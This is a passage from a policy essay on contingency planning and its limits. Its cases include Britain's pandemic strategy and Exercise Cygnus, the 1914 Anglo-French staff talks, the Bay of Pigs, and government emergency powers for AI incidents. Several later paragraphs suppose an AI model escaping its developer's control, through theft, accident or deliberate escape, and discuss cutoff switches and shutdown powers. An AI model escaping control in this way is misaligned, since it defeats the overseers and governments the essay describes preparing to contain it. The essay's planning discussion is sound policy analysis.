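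Feith also objected more generally to this sort of work. In an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record (2004), he said that anyone who tried to tell Rumsfeld what postwar Iraq would look like "would get thrown out of Rumsfeld's office so fast". It is reasonable to distrust predictions, but that's a poor reason to avoid contingency planning. Nobody needed to predict looting to decide which troops would guard the ministries if it started. Even if officials had read the thirteen volumes, though, the Pentagon would not have had more troops.

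### Britain's influenza strategy

Britain's pandemic strategy had the endorsement that the American projects lacked. The Department of Health published it in November 2011, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for it before Covid-19 arrived. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) found major flaws in the strategy that "were there for everyone to see".

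The strategy's authors assumed that half the population would fall ill with influenza and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked. Hallett applies this to the 67 million people living in the country in 2020:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The plan was based on the view that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. Its aim was therefore to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in the first fifteen weeks, rather than to prevent most of them. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice, using legal compulsion only as a last resort. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 struck, said this was a deliberate policy that the government had reaffirmed in 2017.

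The government had no plan for a lockdown when it announced one on 23 March 2020. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that officials had no guidelines for when to impose one and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. The Treasury had not planned for one either. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that nobody had thought such a policy possible until China tried it. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, argued that her department lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett accepted that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use, but thought the Treasury could have worked out the main economic options for several types of pandemic. That work seems small compared with the expected cost of the government's response to Covid-19, which is more than £376 billion.

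Officials had believed the strategy would adapt to other respiratory diseases, and described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything". In practice they planned separately for influenza and for other dangerous infections. For influenza they expected millions of cases and made little attempt to stop transmission. For diseases such as Ebola they traced and isolated people's contacts, but only in small numbers. After the Ebola epidemic, the health service in England commissioned four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. Nobody had prepared to trace contacts on the scale of an influenza pandemic, which Covid-19 required.

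In a statement on the report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) said of the strategy that the government "neither applied it nor adapted it" once the pandemic began. But officials had based their preparations on the strategy for more than eight years, and those preparations caused much of the damage. Public Health England, the agency responsible for detecting outbreaks, expected to test people for surveillance and research, and never planned for mass testing or contact tracing. When ministers decided in March 2020 to suppress the virus, they had no means of doing so without a lockdown.

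Choosing the wrong disease may not have been the main mistake. Hallett's summary says that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that planners failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. Hancock thought that accepting the spread of the virus was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months and had an interest in blaming it, but he is probably right. Ministers would probably not have accepted 300,000 deaths in fifteen weeks from influenza any more readily than from a coronavirus, so they might well have abandoned the strategy even in an influenza pandemic, which it was written for.

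Britain still chose to abandon its pandemic strategy. According to Chatham House, Sweden focused on voluntary measures and personal responsibility. This was closer to what the British strategy had recommended than Britain's own response was. Sweden's death rate from Covid-19 in 2020 was lower than Britain's but far higher than Norway's or Finland's, so both sides of the lockdown debate cite Sweden.

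### Exercise Cygnus

The British government had tested its influenza planning before the pandemic. Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, involved more than 950 people from across government, the health service, local bodies and prisons. It was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 lessons, noting for instance that hospitals and care homes could not take on enough extra patients, and that participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

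A ministerial committee chaired by Theresa May met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic influenza. Hallett found no reference at the meeting to the exercise's main conclusion. The committee did ask officials to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, including whether people outside essential services should stay at home. A new board of officials was supposed to continue this work, but it left those measures out of its plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete.

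An earlier exercise, Exercise Alice, had come closer to the real event. In February 2016, its participants rehearsed the response to an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and they listed twelve actions to take. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and the ones it did not complete included a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Local councils, which would have had to support people in quarantine, were not at the exercise, and their national association learned of it only in 2022.

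Officials blamed the lack of progress on pandemic planning partly on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's plan for leaving the EU without a deal. After being criticised for not preparing for a Leave vote, and then for not preparing for negotiations to fail, the government moved staff from other emergencies to no-deal planning. In November 2018, the chair of the influenza board reminded members that prioritising some work should not mean deprioritising the rest, but the other work was deprioritised anyway. Oliver Dowden, then a minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned a lot about the supply of medicines. Yellowhammer could have both delayed pandemic planning and helped with the response. But Hallett points out that the planning was already late and would have missed its original 2018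 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

The board did finish a draft bill on emergency powers, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. It isn't surprising that the government completed this task, since drafting a law takes a few lawyers and some months, whereas expanding social care or laboratories takes money every year.

The health department's most senior official, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that Britain had been "overreliant on plans, period". His department now puts more emphasis on flexible capabilities, an approach known as capability-based planning. Hallett welcomed the change but recommended a new strategy, with a full review at least every three years.

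### Fantasy documents

When Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him about Exercise Cygnus and the board that was dealing with its lessons. He told the inquiry that this reassured him, because it seemed that "essentially everything was in hand". The American sociologist Lee Clarke had described this reassuring effect twenty years earlier.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that mainly serve to reassure people that an organisation can control a danger, when it has little experience or knowledge to support that claim. He studied plans for large oil spills, for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station, and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Planners often made an unfamiliar event look manageable by comparing it with a familiar one. For example, evacuating cities before a nuclear attack could be presented as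 similar to evacuating them before a hurricane. Many of the planners believed their own plans, and Clarke doesn't claim that they were lying.

The *Exxon Valdez* is his best-known case. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, the oil companies' consortium at the port had an approved plan for a spill of nearly that size. But its response barge was out of service for repairs and arrived hours later than planned. Even if the barge had arrived on time, it would have recovered only a small part of the oil. Nobody had ever cleaned up most of a spill that large at sea. Yet the plan had helped convince regulators that shipping the oil was safe.

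A fair test of a failed plan is whether its drafters had evidence, before the event, that their measures had worked on a similar scale, since any failed plan can look like a fantasy in hindsight. Britain's strategy is a mixed case by this standard. It was frank about how many people might die, which is unusual in a document meant to reassure. But Exercise Cygnus showed that the services could not cope even with the pandemic they had planned for, and people in Britain and abroad continued to believe the country was among the best prepared in the world.

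An unendorsed plan that only a small team has read can reassure the people who wrote it, possibly the only people in government who were worried, but not the public or a regulator.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted outcomes

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, supported Britain's reputation for preparedness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of Covid-19.

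Early studies found that the scores predicted pandemic results poorly. Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared them with the early results of 36 mostly rich countries and gave their conclusion in the title, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries* (2020). Some worldwide comparisons found more reported deaths in countries with higher scores.

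However, those comparisons had two large biases. Countries with high scores tend to record deaths more completely. They also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people. To take invented figures, suppose that a disease kills 5 per cent of the people over 65 who catch it and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, and that all ages are equally likely to be infected. In a country where 20 per cent of people are over 65, it would kill 1,080 of every 100,000 people infected. In a country where 4 per cent are, it would kill 296. If the older country recorded all its deaths and the younger one recorded a third, their official figures would be 1,080 and about 99. The older country would seem to have done eleven times worse, even though infected people of the same age faced the same risk in both.

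*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, compared infection and fatality rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimated infections instead of reported cases and adjusted the fatality rate for age, which accounted for nearly half of the variation in that rate between countries. Preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with either rate. Countries whose people said they trusted the government and each other, however, had fewer infections. If the relationship was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. That is a large assumption, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

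Jorge Ledesma and colleagues got a different result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (2023). They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include many that countries never recorded as Covid-19. After they adjusted for each country's age structure and national income, countries with higher scores on the index had lower death rates.

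This result needs some caution, mainly because the association did not appear when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many poorer countries have no reliable count of pandemic deaths, so the result depends on which model is used to estimate them. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index.

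The index also doesn't fully measure readiness, because its researchers scored countries from public documents. These can show that a government has a plan, but not whether the health secretary has read it or anyone has finished the work. A country could score high and still have all the failures seen in Britain and the United States. Correcting for age or undercounting also does little to explain the result for the United States, which had the highest score but lost a larger share of its population than most other rich countries.

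## When a plan takes the decision away from leaders

Most of the plans that failed had too little influence on leaders, but a plan can also have too much. If officials have prepared only one course of action, leaders in a crisis may have little practical choice but to take it. This lock-in raises a question of legitimacy as well as policy when no elected leader asked for the plan.

### The democratic objection

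The objection to unendorsed planning has three premises:

1. Elected leaders should make a government's gravest choices, because voters can remove them but cannot remove officials.
2. In a crisis, leaders have no time to invent a response, so they choose among those that officials have prepared.
3. Whoever decides which responses to prepare therefore makes part of the choice.

If this is right, officials who prepare a response without a leader's commitment exercise a power nobody gave them. Endorsement doesn't remove the problem entirely, since officials shape every plan they write, but a leader who ordered a plan can read it early and ask for a different one.

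The claim that leaders have no time to invent anything is often overstated. In October 2008, US Treasury staff wrote the terms for buying bank shares in four days. But nobody can train a brigade or write an army's railway timetables that quickly. The objection is therefore strongest when a response depends on people, equipment or agreements that take months to arrange.

Defenders of planning can reply that without a plan, the same officials would have to improvise. A leader who forbids preparation will still receive a memo on the night of the crisis, and its writers will have had no time to consult lawyers or critics. This is a good reply if the early draft gets more scrutiny than the late one, but a draft written in secret may get less. Showing that one plan is better than none also doesn't address the danger of lock-in, which comes from having one plan instead of several.

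### Britain's staff talks with France

From 1906, British and French officers discussed how a British army might fight beside the French against Germany. Most of the British Cabinet did not know about the talks, and historians' counts of the ministers who did range from three to six. In March 1911 an MP asked the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, whether Britain had any obligation to send troops to France. Grey referred him to a published convention and said there was "no other engagement bearing on the subject" (Hansard, 1911). This was formally true, but Grey did not mention the talks.

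Young's *The Asquith Cabinet and the Decision to send an Expeditionary Force* describes how Brigadier-General Henry Wilson, the army's director of military operations, wanted all six home-based divisions to leave for France as soon as war began. A meeting of selected ministers and experts that August seemed to approve. When the rest of the Cabinet discovered the plans later that year, they revolted, and a majority insisted on hearing of any further developments. The talks continued on the understanding that they committed nobody. In letters exchanged in November 1912, the two governments repeated this, but also promised that if they decided to act together, the staffs' plans would "at once be taken into consideration".

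In the last days of July 1914 the Cabinet was close to breaking up. The colonial secretary, Lewis Harcourt, believed that at least nine colleagues would resign with him rather than go to war. Together they would have been a majority of the nineteen ministers. On 1 August the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, met Grey and the lord chancellor, Lord Haldane, half an hour before the Cabinet meeting. All three had been involved in the planning for years. Yet Asquith sent the head of the army a note saying the government was "in no way committed" to sending troops.

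Young thinks the three men ruled out an expedition for the moment to buy time, keeping the opponents of war in the government while leaving themselves free to return to the question. No record of their meeting survives, so he relies on the timing of Asquith's note, which reached the War Office at 11.30, when the Cabinet had been sitting for only half an hour. Another historian, Douglas Newton, calls the decision a victory for the anti-war ministers, but it is hard to see why Asquith would have written the note before they had argued for it.

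Britain declared war on 4 August, after Germany invaded Belgium. The next day Asquith held a War Council with twelve generals, one admiral and three other ministers. Most of them seem to have accepted in principle that the army should go to the continent. They discussed several alternatives to Henry Wilson's plan. Sir John French, who was to command the force, suggested landing at Antwerp to help the Belgians. Sir Douglas Haig had considered keeping the army at home until it was larger. But only Wilson's plan had years of work on trains and shipping behind it. The planners were only partly to blame for this, because Belgium had refused to discuss joint plans for fear of compromising its neutrality.

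Asquith told the Cabinet on 6 August that the army would stay within reach of the sea and might aim for Antwerp. Ministers agreed to send it with what he called "much less demur than I expected". One of them, Jack Pease, wrote to his wife that the force was "not to penetrate into France". On 12 August Henry Wilson, Sir John French and a French officer spent three hours persuading the new war secretary, Lord Kitchener, to assemble the force at Maubeuge, inside France and beside the French army.

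Historians disagree about how far the talks had limited ministers' choices. Keith Wilson (2009), in *To the western front*, quotes the naval historian Julian Corbett, who concluded in 1914 that the arrangements with the French staffs had "fettered our freedom of action". Flamborough Manor's *The STRAITS Trilogy* describes plans so detailed that they allowed no last-minute changes, although nobody could carry them out until ministers had decided. Another chapter from Flamborough Manor argues that the commitment to France, rather than the obligation to Belgium, first moved the Cabinet away from staying out. It heavily qualifies this claim in Grey's case, because he disliked entering talks unless the French pressed him, and Paris had instigated each request for closer co-operation. In Young's account, the politicians had more control. They ignored Henry Wilson's demand that Britain mobilise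 on the same day as France, and held the army back for five days despite protests from generals and diplomats.

Henry Wilson's plan probably did little to bring Britain into the war, but it strongly influenced where the army went. The anti-war ministers who changed their minds mostly did so over Belgium. Once they had, Wilson's plan was the only one ready to carry out.

The case also complicates the democratic objection, because ministers did most of the concealing. When Grey read the 1912 letter to Parliament on 3 August, he left out the sentence about the staffs' plans. In the same speech, which The Lonsdale Battalion reproduces, he said that the Cabinet had learned of the first talks only "much later". A plan known to only some ministers gives them an advantage over their colleagues, but the secrecy also hurt the ministers who kept it. In a memoir that a newspaper printed in 1933, preserved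 by Papers Past, a minister wrote that suspicion about these commitments made it "very much more difficult" for Grey to get the Cabinet to agree in 1914.

### Moltke's answer to the Kaiser

At their meeting on 1 August, Asquith, Grey and Haldane also decided to explore a deal that would keep Britain and France neutral. The German ambassador reported this to Berlin, where Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered mobilisation. The Kaiser was delighted and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia.

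Moltke refused. By his own account, which HistoryNet gives in English, he said that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The arrangements had taken a year, he said, and without them the Kaiser would have a disorganised mob with no supplies. The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," meaning the elder Moltke, who had held the same post during the wars of German unification.

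The deployment to the west went ahead, but the Kaiser interfered with it. Without asking Moltke, he ordered a division not to enter Luxembourg, whose railways the army needed. Moltke refused to sign the written order. Late that night a telegram from the British king showed that the offer had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke proceed.

Moltke's answer is disputed. HistoryNet claims that an equally careful plan for an eastern attack existed, that the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year, and that Moltke never asked the head of the railway section, General von Staab, whether a change was possible. According to Weapons and Warfare, Staab published a book of tables in 1925 showing how four armies could have moved from west to east. But he was defending his department's reputation, and he had years to work out what the Kaiser wanted in an evening. HistoryNet leaves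 out that the general staff had scrapped its eastern deployment plan in April 1913, so officers had already made the choice that the Kaiser wanted to reverse sixteen months later.

Moltke's objection was also strategic. He thought that France, which was already mobilising, would attack from behind once the German army had gone east, and he wanted two French fortresses as a guarantee. So when he said the change was impossible, he partly meant that it was unwise. A leader can argue with advice that a change is unwise, but can dispute a claim that it is impossible only if someone else in the room understands the timetables.

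Some historians have blamed the war on such plans. According to the synopsis printed by Blackwell's, A. J. P. Taylor's book on the mobilisations claims to identify a flaw in the powers' war plans that made war unavoidable once something set it off. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* popularised a similar view, which The National Interest's *The Great War* calls mistaken. Hamilton argues instead that a small group of leaders in each country assessed the situation, considered alternatives and chose war.

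The exchange on 1 August supports Hamilton's view of the decision to fight, since the Kaiser had signed the mobilisation order before he asked for anything different. But it also shows that the plan locked in whom Germany would fight. Germany's only plan began with an invasion of Belgium, which brought Britain into the war alongside Russia and France. The Kaiser complained about this to Moltke a few days later.

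### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed about 1,500 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. President Eisenhower had approved the project in outline, and President Kennedy inherited it.

On 17 March 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to replace Castro's government with one "more acceptable to the U.S." (reprinted in the American Social History Project's *The CIA Proposes a Covert Operation to Overthrow Fidel Castro*). The plan described a slow build-up of guerrillas inside Cuba, led by a small force trained abroad, at a cost of $4.4 million. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1960), Eisenhower said he knew of no better plan, and that only two or three government people should have any contact with the Cubans involved.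 In *Official History of the Bay of Pigs Operation*, the CIA historian Pfeiffer (1979) stresses that this policy was the government's and not only the agency's.

*Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), the CIA's internal inquiry, traces how the project then changed. Supplying the guerrillas had proved difficult and Castro was receiving Soviet arms when, on 4 November 1960, the branch running the project redirected it towards a conventional landing. Eisenhower heard a revised plan at the end of the month and told the agency orally to keep preparing, but he was about to leave office. The branch eventually grew from 40 people to 588, and the cost passed $46 million.

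Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed President-elect John F. Kennedy on the invasion plan, and noted that the purpose was not to seek his approval but "merely to acquaint him of its existence". On 28 January 1961, a week after his inauguration, Kennedy let the preparations continue without authorising an invasion.

The exiles were by then a reason to invade. Thomas Mann, a senior State Department official, had argued against the plan, and in February Richard Bissell, who directed the project, answered him. If the government stood the brigade down, Bissell warned, its angry members would provide "honey for the press bees" (quoted by the A-Mark Foundation). His point can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the president's estimate of the probability of success, and C the cost of cancelling. Suppose that success is worth 100 and failure costs 100 (all invented figures). Going ahead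 is then better than cancelling if

100p − 100(1 − p) > −C, or p > (100 − C) / 200

If cancelling does no harm (C = 0), the president should go ahead only if success is more likely than not, but if C is 60, any probability above 20 per cent is enough. Every recruit and borrowed airstrip raised C, so the CIA could have made an invasion more attractive even if it had reported p honestly.

It was not very clear about p either. American intelligence estimated Castro's forces at 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia. Kirkpatrick found no evidence that a resistance movement was ready to join the landing, and thought the agency should have told Kennedy that success had become doubtful. On 16 March 1961 the CIA presented three alternatives, all of them places to land (A-Mark Foundation). Kennedy preferred the Bay of Pigs, where the landing would look more like a Cuban guerrilla operation. The site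 was surrounded by swamp, and the brigade no longer had mountains nearby to escape into, as it might have under an earlier version of the plan.

Kennedy had reserved the right to cancel the landing until noon on 16 April, the day before it was due, and project leaders had agreed how they would divert the troops to an island off Puerto Rico and disband them. Shortly after noon, Bissell checked with the White House, found that nobody had ordered a diversion, and let the ships go on. That evening Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for dawn. The project's military chief had warned that this would be disastrous, but the two CIA officials who could have telephoned the president declined to.

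"Lock-in" is therefore too strong a term for what happened to Kennedy, though he was under heavy pressure. Kirkpatrick wrote that the operation had "surged far ahead of policy". He was not allowed to judge anyone outside the CIA, so his report can't settle how much of the blame belongs to the two presidents. A draft record of the later investigation, *Memorandum for the Record* (1961), says the government did not formally review after March 1960 whether it needed a paramilitary operation at all.

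### Where officials' authority ends

In both Britain and the United States, the trouble began after officials had done more than write plans. It helps to separate drafting options from preparing the means to carry them out, and both from taking steps that commit the state.

| Work | Staff talks with France | Cuba | Who should permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting options | Studying how to ship an army to France | CIA studies of possible operations in 1959 | No special permission, unless a leader has forbidden it |
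| Preparing means | Dividing the seas between the two navies | Recruiting and training the brigade | The responsible minister, using money voted for the purpose |
| Committing the state | Letting French planners believe British troops would come automatically | Landing the brigade | The leader with authority to order the action |

A leader can shelve a draft without consequence, but once troops have been trained, something must be done with them, and that changes what the leader can sensibly choose. Before Eisenhower saw the CIA's paper in March 1960, the agency had already set up a branch and was supporting exile broadcasts to Cuba. An interdepartmental committee knew of the plans, so this was not a rogue operation, but the president was approving something already under way.

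The hardest cases involve talking to outsiders. Officers can't plan to use French railways without asking the French. But Henry Wilson gave his French counterparts the impression that British troops would automatically follow a French mobilisation, which he had no authority to promise. Under the naval arrangement, France concentrated on the Mediterranean while Britain covered the German threat in northern waters. On 2 August 1914 the Cabinet, still unwilling to send the army, agreed to defend France's northern coast against the German navy.

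A reasonable test is whether somebody outside the government will rely on what officials tell them and suffer if leaders decide otherwise. By this test, an official planning for an escaped AI model may ask a cloud company how quickly it could cut off a customer. Installing a remote switch in the company's data centre needs a minister's approval. Officials also shouldn't promise an allied government on their own that the switch will be used, even if they mean only to reassure it.

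### Emergency powers for AI

An emergency power is also a prepared option that leaders can be tempted to use. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that American states should limit governors' emergency powers over AI before anyone invokes them. Many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but they cover almost any "man-made" danger to life or property. They let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Several states narrowed such powers after Covid-19. Pennsylvania's voters, for instance, limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, but they did so in 2021, after the governor had used the powers and the subject had become partisan.

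Cato wants an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company whose system caused the incident. Public anxiety or an unexamined warning from an AI laboratory would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within perhaps 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, including commandeering property.

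These limits address the right worry, but two of them could cause problems. Cato says none of its reforms would stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but an independent finding could easily take longer than that, particularly if the company controls the evidence. And a state that rules out commandeering property might need to take over a data centre whose owner refuses to shut down an escaped model. A legislature could deal with the delay by allowing reversible measures, such as suspending an account, for two or three days based on a provisional finding.

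Chatham House also wants governments to prepare contingency powers for AI, including rapid access to data and temporary restrictions on operations. The powers would activate automatically when specified conditions occur, subject to scrutiny, "judicial boundaries" and strict transparency. The courts matter here because a legislature may vote too late to help a company whose model officials have already deleted. But automatic activation is especially open to the democratic objection, because whoever writes the trigger decides when the emergency begins. That seems acceptable for demanding data, but much less so for closing down a commercial service, which should require a leader's signature.

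### Safeguards

The most obvious protection against lock-in is to draw up several options that differ in kind. Kennedy's three landing sites would not count, because all three options were landings. One option should be to stand down, with a worked-out answer to questions such as where 1,500 armed exiles will go. Preparing the means to carry out every option would be too expensive, but writing the options down takes little work. The German staff revised its plans every year and dropped the eastern alternative in one of those revisions, so someone other than the drafters should have to approve removing an option.

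Each option also needs a written case against it, preferably by someone who has not worked on it. Kirkpatrick's main criticism of the CIA's planning was that the agency never submitted the project to a "cold and objective appraisal" by experienced people outside the project. He also thought that formal papers, left with the president for written approval, might have prevented the last-minute cancellation of the air strikes. But papers alone will not stop a determined sponsor. Mann's objections reached the right people in February 1961, and Bissell simply wrote a reply. Someone who does not depend on either side therefore has to judge between them.

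Disclosing a plan to a legislature or an inspector would help leaders and their critics learn of it while they can still change it. The best evidence for this in the three cases is the Cabinet revolt of 1911. Ministers who discovered the talks obtained a written statement that Britain was not committed, and Asquith could rely on that position in August 1914. Kirkpatrick, by contrast, reported six months after the invasion. When full disclosure is risky, as with a plan for closing the banks, a small committee of legislators could learn that the plan exists and what powers it assumes, while an inspector reads the rest. An official whose minister has refused a plan has a harder problem, because going to legislators behind the minister's back may itself be a breach of duty. It would be safer to go to an inspector with a legal right to see drafts.

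Approvals should expire. In March 1960 Eisenhower approved a $4.4 million guerrilla programme, and nobody had to ask for a new decision in writing when it became an invasion at ten times the cost. An approval could lapse after a year, when a new leader takes office, or when the project's size or purpose changes beyond a stated limit. Under that rule, when Kennedy took office, Dulles would have had to ask him for a decision, and Kennedy could have refused while the brigade had fewer than 700 men. Officials can also put an expiry date on an unendorsed draft, which at least keeps a successor who finds it years later from mistaking it for policy.

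## When preparation changes a decision

Safeguards against lock-in would be wasted effort if plans had no influence on what leaders do. A plan changes a decision only if, without it, leaders would have chosen something different or made the same choice too late.

This counterfactual test is stricter than the test for adoption, which requires only that decision-makers had the draft to work from. Roosevelt adopted the bank-holiday drafts after he had decided to close the banks, so they pass only if the day or two they saved made a difference. Passing also doesn't show that a plan was good. Henry Wilson's plan probably passes because it strongly influenced where the British army went in 1914, and it would still pass if Antwerp had been the better choice.

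The outcome of a crisis is a poor measure of the plan made for it. In *Contingency planning for crisis management*, Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argue that a response can fail despite successful planning and succeed despite failures of planning. Planners can anticipate only some of the many things that influence a response. Eriksson and McConnell still think planning is valuable, but they warn against expecting too much of planners or rushing to blame them.

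Preparation is especially hard to judge when nothing goes wrong. Before 2000, governments and companies repaired computer programs that stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 ended. *Preparing for the Future* (2000), an article otherwise pessimistic about managers' readiness for crises, calls the success of this effort "quite unexpected". But the New Year would have been just as quiet if the danger had been small all along.

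Dated records can help, particularly any that show what a leader intended before reading the draft. It also helps to look at how leaders handled a similar problem that nobody had planned for, such as the 2008 run on money market funds.

### Four premises

Chorev and Predd argue that leaders should plan for AI shocks without first settling how AI will develop. They write that national security leaders seldom choose their own agendas, and that nobody can be certain how AI will transform national security. They say leaders should therefore be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects, because disruptive events could come this decade or even within the current presidential term. They expect that some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

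Their advice is for policymakers, who may not take it. An official who wants to start planning anyway needs a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Severe shocks will come, and some will involve AI.
2. When a shock comes, leaders draw on whatever is at hand.
3. Drafting a plan is cheap.
4. Leaders will not endorse a plan early enough for officials to finish it.

Few people would dispute that shocks will come. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may keep occurring as autonomous agents spread. Wasil and colleagues point out that experts in counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness already plan for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. But a plan has to be for something in particular, and Mengesha and colleagues object that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted, if it happens at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario has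 five steps, each 70 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The expectation of shocks is therefore a much better reason to prepare in general than to adopt any one plan. Drafters can reduce this problem by defining a plan's trigger without specifying its cause. For example, the trigger "a copy of the model is running on a machine its developer does not control" covers theft, accident and deliberate escape.

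In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an undated post about influencing AI policy after a crisis, gabsherm enthusiastically defends the second premise, claiming that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on existing proposals, relationships and people whom legislators already trust. One of the post's examples is a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022, after the SolarWinds hack of 2020. The law drew heavily on the work of a commission that had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the hack became public. Another example is the PATRIOT Act, which used surveillance proposals that existed before September 11 but had lacked political support.

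gabsherm presents all this as a hypothesis to test, which is the right way to treat it. The examples are all successes, and the reporting law took so long that Congress could have written something new. The post also seems to confuse the Treasury's three-page bank-rescue proposal of September 2008 with the memo of that spring. Outsiders should also notice that, as gabsherm admits, the legislation in all three cases came out of relationships inside government.

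Broader evidence gives less support to the idea that crises cause reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that had signed up to an international programme to reduce disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5 between 2007 and 2015, and about three quarters of the countries reported progress. The relationship between unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first half of the period and improvement in the second half was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses.

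This is the best reason to doubt that a shock will make leaders adopt a plan, but it isn't conclusive. A government that has just handled a flood badly may rate itself lower, which would hide real improvement. The scores also measure standing policy over several years, while a contingency plan is meant for decisions during the emergency. Nor do they distinguish countries that had a proposal ready from countries that had none. Measures to strengthen preparedness did change more after disasters with larger economic losses, though that result varied with the historical period the researchers used as a baseline.

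"Whatever is at hand" may also be experience instead of a document. *The value of crisis plans* (2020) followed three Swedish public bodies during a water pollution incident. The people who dealt with the pollution hadn't written the crisis plan, and it hadn't been written for them. They relied on their professional knowledge and earlier experience. The study concludes that staff who know the place and the task can improvise in an unknown situation, and that a plan becomes valuable when the task is unknown. An escaped AI model would probably involve both kinds of task. Engineers at a cloud company know how to suspend an account, but a minister may never have had to decide whether to order a suspension.

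How much work drafting takes depends on what officials draft. Sarrazin's paper took a weekend and the bank-rescue memo a few weeks, but both left most of the practical work for later. In *A plan for (certain) failure*, Brown and Eriksson (2008) write that plans take significant resources to develop and maintain, and ask whether they are as relevant as they could be to the organisations they guide. Maintenance is easy to forget because nobody notices when it stops. A plan for an escaped model would need updated telephone numbers every few months and a fresh legal review whenever the law changed. Officials can therefore easily produce an options paper without a leader's support, but a plan that an agency could carry out tomorrow takes much more work and is hard to produce without that support.

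The last premise is partly about timing. Planning has to start long before the crisis, as RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also concludes, and leaders seldom want to commit that early. But officials may also assume that leaders would refuse when no leader has done so. In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act at once on the most challenging scenarios. The exercise didn't commit anyone to a plan, but the government at least permitted the discussion.

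Sometimes leaders have already considered a plan and rejected it. The obstacle is then their disagreement rather than a lack of time, so the democratic objection applies in full. The argument that endorsement cannot be obtained in time can still justify drafting options, but not preparing the means to carry them out.

### Planning for the worst case

Chorev and Predd fault policymakers for failing to plan for the most challenging results of foreseeable trends. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a critique of governments' use of fictional scenarios about AI, describes the dangers of such planning. Planners normally estimate both the likelihood and the impact of each outcome. When they can't estimate likelihood, they may focus on impact alone, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking.

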